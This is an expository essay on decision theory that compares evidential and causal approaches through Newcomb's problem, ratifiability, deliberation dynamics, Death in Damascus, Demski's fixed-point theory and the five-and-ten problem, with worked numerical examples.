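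Causal theories that normally agree give different answers here. The agent is certain of a single dependency hypothesis, on which betting would give her an even chance of heads, so Lewis's formula reduces to V(bet), which is −4.85, the same as Jeffrey's value. An imaging theory that follows the coin's chances gives 2.5. Gallow's proof that the two theories agree assumes that the agent has no evidence of this kind about the future. Lewis thought such cases were harder than Newcomb's problem. Huw Price used them to argue for a blend of causal and evidential decision theory, while Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that causal decision theory can handle them on its own.

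### Disagreements about cases and about reasons

Some of these disputes are about what a case involves, and better descriptions and formulas could settle them. Evidentialists who say that a craving would reveal the gene agree that the smoker should smoke if smoking does no harm. They deny only that smoking would still be evidence of cancer once she has noticed her craving. Likewise, a causal theorist can look for a better account of what would happen if Suzie took Bet 1, while agreeing that she should take Bet 2.

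Newcomb's problem is different, because the two sides agree about the facts of the case. Both accept that taking one box is worth 900,000 as news and that taking both adds 1,000 whatever the predictor did. They disagree about what counts as a reason to act. The causal theorist thinks an agent has a reason to perform an act when things would go better if she did. The evidentialist thinks it is enough that she can expect things to be better given that she does.

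A voting example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that the causal view isn't always the more natural one. Someone values her candidate's victory at 100 and defeat at −100, and voting costs her 1. She puts the chance that her vote decides the election at about 0.0001, so the expected benefit of what her vote causes is only about 0.02. But she also thinks that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will decide as she does, for the same reasons. Her decision to vote is then evidence that they will vote too. If this evidence raises her probability that the candidate wins by more than 0.005, voting has a higher desirability than not voting.

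Many people deciding whether to vote ask what would happen if everyone like them stayed home, and they don't think of this as managing the news. A causal theorist can say that they are really moved by fairness or civic duty, and that these motives belong in the utilities. That may often be true, but someone could care only about the election result and still find the thought persuasive.

The causal view seems stronger to me when the agent can see that the good result is already settled, as in the smoking case, and weaker when it requires her to count on outcomes she is certain won't occur, as in Suzie's case.

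## Does deliberation remove the link between act and state?

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem only if the agent's choice is still evidence about what is in the opaque box when she makes it. Ellery Eells and, for a time, Jeffrey himself argued that it isn't. On their view, an agent who has thought carefully about what she believes and wants already has the evidence that her act would provide. The probability of the million is then the same given either act, so by Jeffrey's formula taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

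### Tickles and metatickles

Suppose the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, her choice tells her nothing more about the million. The tickle screens off the act from the state. In general, T screens off an act A from a state S if

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T),

so that someone who knows T learns nothing further about S from A.

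*Decision* applies this to the smoking gene, a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in 1959. A smoker with the bad version of the gene has a 0.9 chance of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 chance of cancer. With the good version, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. If she thinks she has a 0.3 chance of having the bad version, her probability of cancer is 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits. But the gene screens off smoking from cancer. If she knew she had the bad version, her probability of cancer would be 0.2 whether she continued or quit, and if she knew she had the good version, it would be 0.01. With Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is more desirable by 1.8 while she is unsure about the gene, but continuing is more desirable by at least 4.2 once she knows which version she has.

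Few smokers know their genes, and nobody gets a tickle from a box of money. Eells thought a rational agent has something just as good, a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Some common cause C, such as a gene or the trait the predictor relies on, influences both the act A and the state S.
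2. In a rational agent, C can influence the act only through her beliefs and desires. If T describes these fully, then P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
3. She knows her own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and T can drop out: P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
4. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
5. The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about C, so it is no longer evidence about the state.

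A common cause may not work only through beliefs and desires. A gene might make someone so impulsive that she lights a cigarette just after concluding that she shouldn't. Eells assumed that the agent considers any such influence too small to matter.

Lewis objected to the assumption about self-knowledge. He accepted that Newcomb's problem can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes knowing one's own mind, but he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires the agent to have a probability for every dependency hypothesis, and that we should compare the best version of each theory. This is a fair way to compare ideals, but it doesn't help someone who knows she can't tell exactly how strong her desires are and who still gets different advice from the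 two theories.

### Ratifiable decisions

Jeffrey's own version of the idea, in the 1983 edition of his book, distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, no other act would be more desirable than the one she decided on.

To apply this to Newcomb's problem, suppose that the predictor forecasts the agent's decision with 90% reliability, and that if she somehow fails to carry it out, her failure has nothing to do with the forecast. Her decision then screens off her act from the contents of the box:

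| Supposed decision | Probability of the million | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both is better in each row, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

The assumption about failures matters. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, discusses a prisoner's dilemma, due to Bas van Fraassen, in which it doesn't hold. Two prisoners serve four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. Each thinks that whatever might stop her from carrying out her decision would also stop the other. Suppose one has decided to confess. If she stays silent after all, the other has probably stayed silent too, so silence has the higher desirability and her decision isn't ratifiable. Deciding to stay silent is ratifiable. Jeffrey was nevertheless sure that confessing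 was right, and he stopped treating ratifiability as a general solution.

Sobel doubts that such cases are plausible, because a stroke might stop one prisoner from confessing but is unlikely to stop both. Two copies of a program with the same fault seem a more natural example. Eells and Elliott Sober objected instead that an agent has little reason to apply a theory of rational choice if she thinks her act will match the other prisoner's whatever she decides. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that slips can be correlated without being so common that deciding is pointless. This seems right. If a prisoner expects to carry out 99 decisions in 100, her decision matters a good deal, and the correlation between the rare slips is still enough to make the wrong decision ratifiable.

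In Sobel's own counterexample, someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes an invisible "POPCORN" signal on the screen when, and only when, there is some left, and that she would go to the counter only under its influence. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, and Jeffrey's formula favours going. When she notices that she is about to go, she becomes more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. Eventually she is convinced that there is popcorn, so going would give her no new evidence.

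Here deliberation removes the correlation, as Eells said it would, but she ends up walking to an empty counter. Her inclination to go came from a calculation, not from a signal, so it was a poor reason to expect popcorn. This difficulty doesn't show up in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better whatever the agent believes about the million. Whether to go for popcorn depends on how likely it is that there is any, so deliberation has to leave the agent with a sensible probability for the state as well as make the act and the state independent.

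### What Skyrms made of ratifiability

Skyrms gives ratifiability an exact definition. Let the Ks be states that the agent can't influence. The value of an act B on the supposition that she does A is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(B and K),

and A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The formula takes the probabilities from one act and the outcomes from another.

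Someone who has already judged which states the agent can't influence could just use Savage's formula, and Skyrms recommends this as simpler. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, likewise concludes that ratificationist arguments, when valid, presuppose causal decision theory.

Skyrms proves that if the agent becomes certain that she will do an act, and it stays ratifiable through the last stretch of deliberation, then the act has the highest value by Savage's formula when she acts. The proof assumes only that the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously.

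Skyrms also proves that deliberation can't always bring Jeffrey's and Savage's formulas into agreement. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for it, worth 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. If the prediction is wrong, she gets nothing, but she is certain that it is right. By Jeffrey's formula, the acts are worth 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation. Suppose she settles on Act 1. She is then certain that the demon has prepared for Act 1, so by Savage's formula Act 1 is worth 1 and Act 2 is worth nothing. To make the formulas agree, she would have to start giving some probability to a wrong prediction, which she had ruled out, even though she has learned nothing to change her mind. A bettor could exploit that change to make her lose money for certain. Skyrms allows that a defender of Jeffrey might answer by forbidding such extreme starting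 opinions.

Sometimes the only ratifiable act is a bad one. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* credits this objection to Skyrms and illustrates it with a black box and a white box. If an almost perfect predictor expects the agent to open the black box, he puts $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If he expects her to open the white box, he puts $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. Whichever box she decides to open, she should then expect the other to hold more, so neither decision is ratifiable. She can also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor expects this, he leaves both boxes empty. Opening neither is ratifiable but clearly worse than opening either box.

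The post suggests that being undecided between the boxes should also count as an option. It would be ratifiable, and worth much more than a cent. But as the post admits, this doesn't help an agent who dislikes leaving things open or who faces a penalty for it.

### A tie at one part in a thousand

Eells and Jeffrey described where deliberation should end without saying much about how it gets there. To test whether it does get there, we need to know how far the correlation has to fall before Jeffrey's formula favours taking both boxes. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box, and let the gap be P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes). Then

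Des(both) − Des(one) = 1,000 − 1,000,000 × gap,

so the acts tie when the gap is exactly 0.001. The gap starts at 0.8 if the predictor is 90% reliable, so deliberation has to remove nearly all of it.

Jeffrey modelled how this might happen. In *Decision*, the agent's choice and the prediction are like two tickets drawn independently from one urn. Some tickets say "one box" and the rest say "both", in unknown proportions. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely, so her own ticket is a good clue to the predictor's. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that most of the tickets say "both", much as if she had watched a long run of "both" tickets come out. After t such tickets the gap is 1/(t + 3):

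| "Both" tickets seen | P(box empty given both) | P(box empty given one) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 997 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

After the 998th ticket, taking both boxes is more desirable. If she knew the exact proportion, she would learn nothing about the predictor's ticket from her own, and the gap would be zero.

### Skyrms's model and its two end points

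Skyrms tested the idea with a model of deliberation that Huttegger reconstructs. Let q be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. The model has two rules:

- q rises while taking both has the higher desirability, falls while taking one does, and stays put when they tie.
- The gap depends continuously on q and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

The second rule is there because an agent who is nearly certain what she will do already has nearly all the information her act could give her. Without the rule, the gap would stay at 0.8 and she would keep growing more certain of taking one box.

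To see what the rules imply, suppose that the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), a formula chosen only because it gives 0.8 when q is one half:

| q | Gap | More desirable | What happens to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | both boxes | rises |
| about 0.0003 | 0.001 | neither | stays |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | one box | falls |
| about 0.9997 | 0.001 | neither | stays |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | both boxes | rises |

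An agent who starts undecided leans towards one box, and q falls until it reaches about 0.0003. If q fell any further, the gap would drop below 0.001, taking both would look better, and q would rise again, so this tie is stable. The tie near 0.9997 is unstable, because after a small move in either direction q keeps moving away from it. Only an agent who starts more than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up certain of it.

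Deliberation can thus stably end with the agent either certain that she will take both boxes or almost sure that she will take one, but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Skyrms counts this second state as indecision, because the two acts are equally desirable and she has no reason to shift towards either. Evidential decision theory then permits her to take one box, which causal decision theory forbids.

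Eells answered with a model in which the agent feels some urgency to act and so avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that the agent's impatience isn't part of her beliefs or her preferences among outcomes, so a theory that relies on it is a new decision theory rather than a defence of Jeffrey's.

### A correlation that keeps shrinking

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for q but changes the rule for the gap. In Skyrms's model the gap can't change unless q does, so when the acts tie, both stop changing, even though the act is still evidence about the million. Huttegger asks why a rational agent would stop thinking at that point, since she still has something to learn about herself. In his model, P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes) move towards each other as long as they differ, whether or not q is changing, and once they are equal they stay equal.

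Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves every minute. For more than nine minutes, taking one box has the higher desirability, so the agent becomes steadily more confident that she will take one. During the tenth minute, the gap falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes becomes more desirable. q then reverses direction, and she ends up certain that she will take both. A faster or slower process would change only the time of this reversal.

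Huttegger shows that this happens from every starting point, except perhaps when she is already certain of her choice, because some versions of the rule for q never change a probability of exactly 0. The result holds for a wide class of processes because it depends only on the directions in which the probabilities move. The indecision in Skyrms's model is fragile, because even if the gap stopped shrinking at a tie, any further reduction would start her moving towards taking both boxes.

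The model assumes that the correlation disappears, and it follows that the agent takes both boxes. The model doesn't show that thinking about one's own beliefs and desires removes the correlation, and Huttegger says that such thinking doesn't always do so. Deliberation might keep repeating itself without producing any information. The agent might also believe that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't discover by introspection. If that belief leaves a gap of 0.05, taking one box is still more desirable by $49,000.

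According to Huttegger, such a belief isn't irrational, but an agent who holds it doesn't expect to be fully effective. She thinks something other than her beliefs, desires and standard for choosing affects what she does. In his terms, she doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", and he regards agents who do as the natural subject of decision theory. A causal agent could be in the same uncomfortable position, although she would still take both boxes.

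This limit seems more serious than Huttegger suggests. The most natural explanation of such accurate predictions is that the predictor knows people better than they know themselves. The agent has to be confident that introspection will remove all but a tiny part of the predictor's advantage, and nothing in the story gives her reason to think so.

The model also has a problem if the agent understands it. Skyrms points out that a coherent agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If she knows that she will end up certain of taking both boxes, she must be certain of it now. The model can therefore describe only an agent who doesn't foresee where her deliberation will lead.

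### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a harder case in 1978. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already written down the city where he will wait, and he is very good at predicting where people will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Khan values survival at 10 and the cost of fleeing at 1:

| Act | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
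|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is 99% reliable, staying has a desirability of 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so under evidential decision theory she should stay and save the cost of the journey. Causal decision theory gives no stable advice. As she becomes confident of staying, Death is more likely to be in Damascus and fleeing looks better, and the reverse happens as she becomes confident of fleeing. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* notes that Skyrms's "mean demon", who arranges a penalty for whichever act he predicts, poses the same kind of problem. Some causal theorists recommend letting a chance device decide, with a slightly less than even chance of fleeing.

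Khan applies Huttegger's model to this case. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and y the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing 9 − 10y, so the acts tie when x + y = 0.9. This tie depends on the sum of the two probabilities, whereas the tie in Newcomb's problem depends on their difference. Deliberation is supposed to reduce the difference to zero, but it may not change the sum at all.

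Khan thinks x and y most plausibly approach each other at the same speed, since there is no reason to trust either more. Their sum then stays constant, and the agent's starting opinions determine what she does. If x and y start at 0.01 and 0.99, they meet at 0.5 and she stays. If they start at 0.05 and 0.75, they meet at 0.4 and she flees. If x and y could move at different speeds, she might end up choosing the chance device that some causal theorists recommend, but only if the speeds were exactly right. Khan concludes that the model reconciles the two theories in Newcomb's problem but not here.

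The beliefs she ends up with are also odd. In Khan's model, the woman who started with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 becomes certain that she will stay, and thinks it equally likely that Death is waiting in either city. Yet she began by believing that he almost always finds people. If she had learned from her decision what she would learn from her act, she would be nearly certain that he was in Damascus. Averaging the two probabilities makes the act uninformative by discarding what she knew about Death. A better model would let both probabilities change with her inclination, as Jeffrey's urn does, but then fleeing would look better as soon as she was fairly sure of staying, and she would be as unsettled as the causal agent.

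### Whether Newcomb problems are decisions

Jeffrey eventually tried a different defence, arguing in *Decision* that Newcomb problems don't describe decisions at all. In an ordinary decision, the probabilities of the acts change as the agent makes up her mind, but the probabilities of the states given each act stay fixed. Jeffrey calls this constancy "rigidity" and treats it as the sign that she sees her act as a cause. For example, a student can become more confident that she will study without changing her view of how much studying helps.

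In Fisher's smoking case, the fixed probabilities are those of continuing or quitting given the *gene*. A smoker with the bad version has a 0.9 chance of continuing and one with the good version has a 0.5 chance, whatever they think. Neither can make it nearly certain that she will quit. According to Jeffrey, such a smoker isn't making up her mind but "trying to discover how it is already made up". She can prefer to continue, as someone with a lottery ticket prefers to win, but continuing and quitting aren't her options.

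Jeffrey also complains that Newcomb problems specify too much. Suppose the agent's probability for the million is 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both, and her probability of taking one box is 0.9 given that the million is there. Together, these figures imply that her unconditional probability of taking one box is exactly 0.5. She can't become more confident of either act without giving up one of the figures, so she can't decide while all three stay fixed. Jeffrey compares the problem to Escher's picture of an endless staircase, in which each step looks possible but the staircase as a whole is impossible.

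Joyce answers, as before, that an agent's beliefs about her own choice make themselves true. The evidence she creates by deciding can outweigh any correlation she believed in beforehand, so she can still see her choice as free. Joyce concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

Jeffrey's argument seems strong for the smoker if her genes fix her chances of quitting. It is weaker for Newcomb's original problem, where nothing stops the agent from taking either one box or both. Jeffrey admits that this is what makes the problem so strange. The complaint about too many fixed figures doesn't help him either, because Newcomb's problem needs only the probabilities of the million given each act. If the agent's confidence in the predictor doesn't change while she deliberates, those probabilities stay fixed too. By Jeffrey's own test, she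 would then count as seeing her choice as a cause of the million, although she knows that it isn't.

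## How an agent knows what it controls and evaluates acts it will not perform

Jeffrey's rigidity test fails to pick out an agent's acts, and nothing else in the algebra distinguishes "I study tonight", which the student can decide, from "it rains tonight", which she can't. If she is to choose the proposition with the highest desirability, she needs to know which propositions are options for her.

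### What an agent can make true

Taken literally, Jeffrey's description of an act as something the agent can make true if she pleases lets in too much, because she can also make true whatever her acts are sure to bring about. If the student always studies by her desk lamp, she can make "the lamp is on" true whenever she pleases. As long as the lamp is on only when she studies, counting it as an act does no harm, since both propositions have the same desirability. But suppose that she is equally likely to study or skip, and that when she skips, her flatmate uses the lamp half the time. The desirability of "the lamp is on" is then

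(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2)) / 0.75 = 0,

which is not what she could expect from any decision open to her.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a case where a mistake of this kind changes the advice. Someone will be rewarded if she closes her eyes unintentionally and punished if she closes them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open, so if they do close, it will probably be by accident. Suppose the reward is worth 10 and the punishment −10, and that if her eyes close, there is a 95% chance it is by accident. "I close my eyes" then has a desirability of 9, against 0 for keeping them open. She can make it true at will, but she would then be closing her eyes on purpose and would get −10.

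Schwarz wants general rules for what counts as an option. On his account, an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about, and a decision is available if she would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever she wants, but a hiker at a junction will turn left or right depending on what she wants. Three conditions then link options to abilities:

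- Ability: the agent can make every option true.
- Cover: for anything she can make true, there is an option that would make it true if she chose it.
- Maximality: no option follows from another option.

Maximality removes "I close my eyes" once "I close my eyes on purpose" is on the list. It also removes "the lamp is on" if the student's option is "I study with the lamp on".

Fuller descriptions of an option can also cause problems. Suppose the hiker finds a blueberry bush but can't tell whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. She can make it true that she eats a blueberry. But conditioning on "I eat a blueberry" rules out the poison, so eating would look safe even if she were nearly sure that the berries were tutsan. An option therefore must not include information she lacks. Schwarz considers requiring that an option be something she could rationally become certain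 of just by making a decision.

### Options with no content of their own

Hardly any ordinary proposition meets that requirement. Someone might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that she has just become paralysed, which would have a value of −1,000,000 for her. Conditioning on "I raise my arms" rules out paralysis, so raising them comes out at least 1 better than leaving them down. But her fear of paralysis surely gives her no reason to raise them.

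An obvious fallback is to describe the option as "I decide to raise my arms", but Schwarz doubts that people are infallible about their own decisions either. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and to the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls thousands of slightly different positions of his body but has no descriptions that distinguish them. His options have to be specific enough to distinguish these positions, but also vague enough for him to be certain of them.

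In a less well-known proposal for such cases, Jeffrey represented a choice as an assignment of probabilities instead of a single proposition. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. Schwarz asks where the 0.8 comes from. If the robot learns that the floor is probably slippery, the figure should fall, perhaps to 0.5, but the proposal doesn't explain how the robot works this out.

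His own solution adds a new element, called a tag, to the algebra for each internal state that controls the agent's behaviour, such as a motor command. The command L has the tag L*, which doesn't mean "I move left" or describe any circuit. The robot learns from experience that it moves left with probability 0.8 given L*, and less often when the floor is slippery. If it chooses L*, it becomes certain of L*, and the command goes out. Since a tag doesn't logically imply anything about the outside world, conditioning on it can't rule out paralysis or poison by definition.

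This deals well with the problem of description. It also divides the question of what an agent controls into two parts. The robot has to learn what its commands do, but not which tags are options, because its design settles that. Schwarz describes a case in which the design fails. A demon will strike a person down if it detects that she is about to decide to turn left. She still has the tag for turning left, so she may pick an option that she can't carry out. Schwarz is inclined to say that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases.

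The proposal also departs from Jeffrey's view of acts as "ingredients in states of nature". Schwarz concludes that this view isn't quite right, because his tags are not ways the world might be. The tags have probabilities and belong to the same algebra as propositions about the weather, but they are about as separate from the rest of that algebra as Savage's acts were from his states.

### Acts as beliefs that make themselves true

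*FixDT* (Demski 2023), by contrast, does without a special class of acts. The title is short for "fixed-point decision theory", a name Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. In this theory, an act is anything in the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. Demski's first example is the magical railway platform in *Harry Potter*, which a traveller can reach only if she believes she can. Joyce had said something similar about ordinary decisions, where the student's belief that she will study helps make her open the book.

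The theory represents the agent's view of such connections as a function f. It takes the probabilities she might settle on and returns the probabilities that would be correct if she did. For rain, f is constant, because the chance is 0.3 whatever she believes. For the platform, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. She then follows two rules:

- She settles only on a probability p for which f(p) = p. Such a p is a fixed point of f.
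- If there are several fixed points, she settles on the one with the highest expected utility.

A fixed point need not exist. Consider the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If she does, it is true and should have probability 1, and if she doesn't, it is false and should have probability 0. Demski avoids this by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point, and regards the requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know herself. A continuous f can fall very steeply from 1 to 0 around one half, but f(p) must equal p somewhere in the fall.

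Spohn said he had never seen a decision rule that needed a probability for a present act. In this theory, the agent chooses only probabilities, and the motor or the hand responds to them. The student's lamp still responds to her decision as surely as her studying does, but this is no longer a problem because the theory has no list of acts from which the lamp must be excluded. Newcomb's problem returns, however. If the predictor can read the agent's probabilities, the contents of the opaque box respond to them just as her hand does, and the theory treats both as under her control. A causal theorist will object to that. Demski makes a related concession about cooperation between agents who believe their probabilities are linked. He thinks such cooperation is little better supported in this theory than in evidential decision theory.

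*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) takes up the idea under the heading "Actions are beliefs", in a sketch of agents whose beliefs can be partly inconsistent.

### Two ways to wire a motor

Demski thinks the theory succeeds only if an agent can *learn* what it controls. Let x be a robot's probability that its motor will turn on, and f(x) the actual chance that it does. A reviewer of *FixDT* suggests two curves for comparison:

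Wiring 1: f(x) = ½ + ½ ∛(2x − 1)

Wiring 2: f(x) = ½ + ½ (2x − 1)³

| Robot's probability x | Chance under wiring 1 | Chance under wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.504 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both wirings have fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. If running the motor is worth 10 and leaving it off is worth 0, a robot that knows either curve should settle on 1, and the motor will run.

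The two wirings behave differently near the fixed points. Under wiring 1, if a robot starts with a probability of 0.6 and keeps correcting it to match the facts, the probability moves to 0.79, 0.92 and then 0.97. The points 0 and 1 are attracting, and 0.5 is repelling. Under wiring 2, a probability that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.76, 0.57 and then 0.50, so 0 and 1 are repelling.

Now suppose that the robot has two motors and knows that one of them responds to its expectations while the other turns on and off like a fair coin. It doesn't know which is which, and gives each possibility a weight of one half. Its probability for the left motor must then satisfy

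x = ½ f(x) + ½ × ½.

With wiring 1, this has solutions at about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. A robot that wants the left motor to run picks 0.68 and keeps its probability for the right motor at 0.5. If the left motor is the one that responds, it turns on with probability 0.85. When the robot sees it turn on, the weight for "the left motor responds" rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the best fixed point rises to 0.75. Over time, both figures approach 1, so the robot learns that it controls the left motor.

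With wiring 2, let w be the weight the robot gives to "the left motor responds". The equation for a fixed point simplifies to w(2x − 1)³ = 2x − 1, and for any w below 1 its only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.5. The robot therefore has to expect the left motor to turn on half the time. The motor does so, just as a coin would, and the weights never change. Turning the motor on reliably is a fixed point of the true curve, but the robot can't use that fixed point unless it is already certain of the curve.

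Attraction doesn't solve every problem either. Suppose the robot has one motor with wiring 1 and divides its weight equally between the truth and the false hypothesis that the chance is always x/2. Expecting the motor to run is no longer a fixed point, since the average of the two predictions at x = 1 is 0.75. The only fixed point is 0, so the robot expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this correctly, so the false one never loses weight.

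Demski draws on active inference, a theory on which agents act by predicting success and then making the prediction come true. One could build motors that shift the robot's probabilities towards better results before acting on them. But such a motor would have to rank the results, so it might as well make the decision itself. Alternatively, the robot could bias its own probabilities. Demski compares this to a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them, so that each week there are about 5% more runs than forecast and honest reporters keep raising their figures. If the network tells them to report 10% less than they expect, viewers may learn to add the 10% back, and the published numbers are no longer anyone's probabilities.

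The reviewer doesn't see what is wrong with using only attracting fixed points. That view seems fair for motors, since engineers can choose the wiring. The bank runs are a better reason for Demski's dissatisfaction, because nobody designed the depositors' behavior and the attracting fixed point there is the bad one.

### When the alternative has probability zero

A robot that is certain it will turn its motor on gives probability 0 to leaving it off. Jeffrey's formula then can't evaluate leaving it off, because the probability of any result given that act is 0/0.

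*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the difficulty for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. The agent will perform exactly one act, and an accurate enough description of the world gives every other act probability zero, so there is nothing to compare that act with. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a fairness requirement. When we test a decision theory on a problem, the probabilities we give the agent should match what happens when agents of that kind face the problem. If the theory always picks the same act, the others must have probability zero.

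Spohn would say that the agent becomes certain of what she will do only after comparing her options, when she no longer needs the comparison. This answer works well for a person who makes up her mind once, but less well for a program that can read its own code or for anyone who has faced the same choice a thousand times and always done the same thing.

One response is never to choose an act of probability zero. *Coherent Care* counts this as a defect, because whoever sets the probabilities could then force the agent to do anything. Under this rule, if the student is told that she has no chance of studying, she must skip. She could instead study anyway, which would show that the probability was wrong.

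### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show how self-knowledge can badly interfere with a simple choice. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whatever it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and $10 otherwise.

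Given enough time to search, the agent takes $5, not the $10 one would expect. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it and takes $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take $10, so the second half, read as a material conditional, is automatically true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can establish this by studying its own code.
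5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" can also prove S. The program therefore proves S and takes $5.

Further thought won't correct the mistake, since S is true of a program that takes $5. The mistake is using a material conditional as a guide to what would happen. The same kind of conditional caused trouble when Jeffrey tried to turn Savage's acts into propositions. An agent who uses conditional probabilities doesn't make this mistake, but if she knows that she will take $5, she has no probability for what she would get by taking $10.

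Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that searches for the shortest proofs first. In this simple environment it takes the $10, because it can easily prove what each bill is worth. In an environment that pays the same but is harder to predict, the misleading proof may be shorter. They also point out that people don't have this difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but this odd prediction doesn't stop her from taking the $10. An agent is in danger when it is about to take the $5 and has equally odd expectations about the $10.

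### Deleting acts from the model

The difficulty is worse for an austere agent, who drops the acts she will not perform from her model altogether. An agent who merely gave them probability zero could still treat them as serious possibilities, in Levi's sense.

A reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* commented that austerity seems to have an odd relationship with claims about what would have happened. A co-author replied that this was "a feature, not a bug", and that much of this talk is really about the future. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and learns after each choice what was in both. When she says "I should have chosen the other room", the useful part of her thought is what she can apply to her next choice.

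Another comment raised a harder case, transparent Newcomb. Both boxes are transparent, and the small one holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if he expects that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees that it is full. Taking both boxes would get her an extra $1,000, but agents who would do that hardly ever see a full box. The reader asked whether an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time, and then learn to change how she decides so that she does better later.

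The answer seems to depend on whether she thinks the predictor can make a mistake. If she is certain he can't, "the large box is full and I take both" has probability zero from the start, so austerity excludes it from her model. When she sees the full box, her model contains only one act, so she leaves the small box and gets the million. A comment on *Coherent Care* makes a similar point, that taking both boxes isn't an available act if the predictor is perfect and honest. If she thinks he is only 99% reliable, taking both stays in the model. Once she conditions on seeing the million, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking only the large box, and agents like her average 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

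It would be strange for so much to depend on the last 1%. The agent with the perfect predictor does well, but she never compared leaving the small box with taking it, and the same deletion could just as easily have left her with a bad act. *Coherent Care* defends a different solution, updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a policy covering every observation she might make, as if she hadn't yet made any. Jeffrey's algebra can contain the proposition "I would leave the small box if I saw the large one full", and before she looks, its desirability is about a million. But she has to evaluate it with the probabilities she had then, which austerity requires her to discard.

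### Acts that happen only when something is wrong

Giving every act a small positive probability removes the division by zero, but the resulting values may be misleading. Imagine a student who skips revision about one evening in 100, and nine times out of ten because she is falling ill. Tonight she is well prepared. If she is healthy, her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.8 if she skips, so with the usual utilities studying is worth 2 and skipping 3. If she is ill and skips, her chance of passing is only 0.1, which is worth −4. She studies only when healthy, so the desirability of studying is 2. The desirability of skipping is

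0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.3.

Conditioning on skipping has mostly told her what it would be like to be ill.

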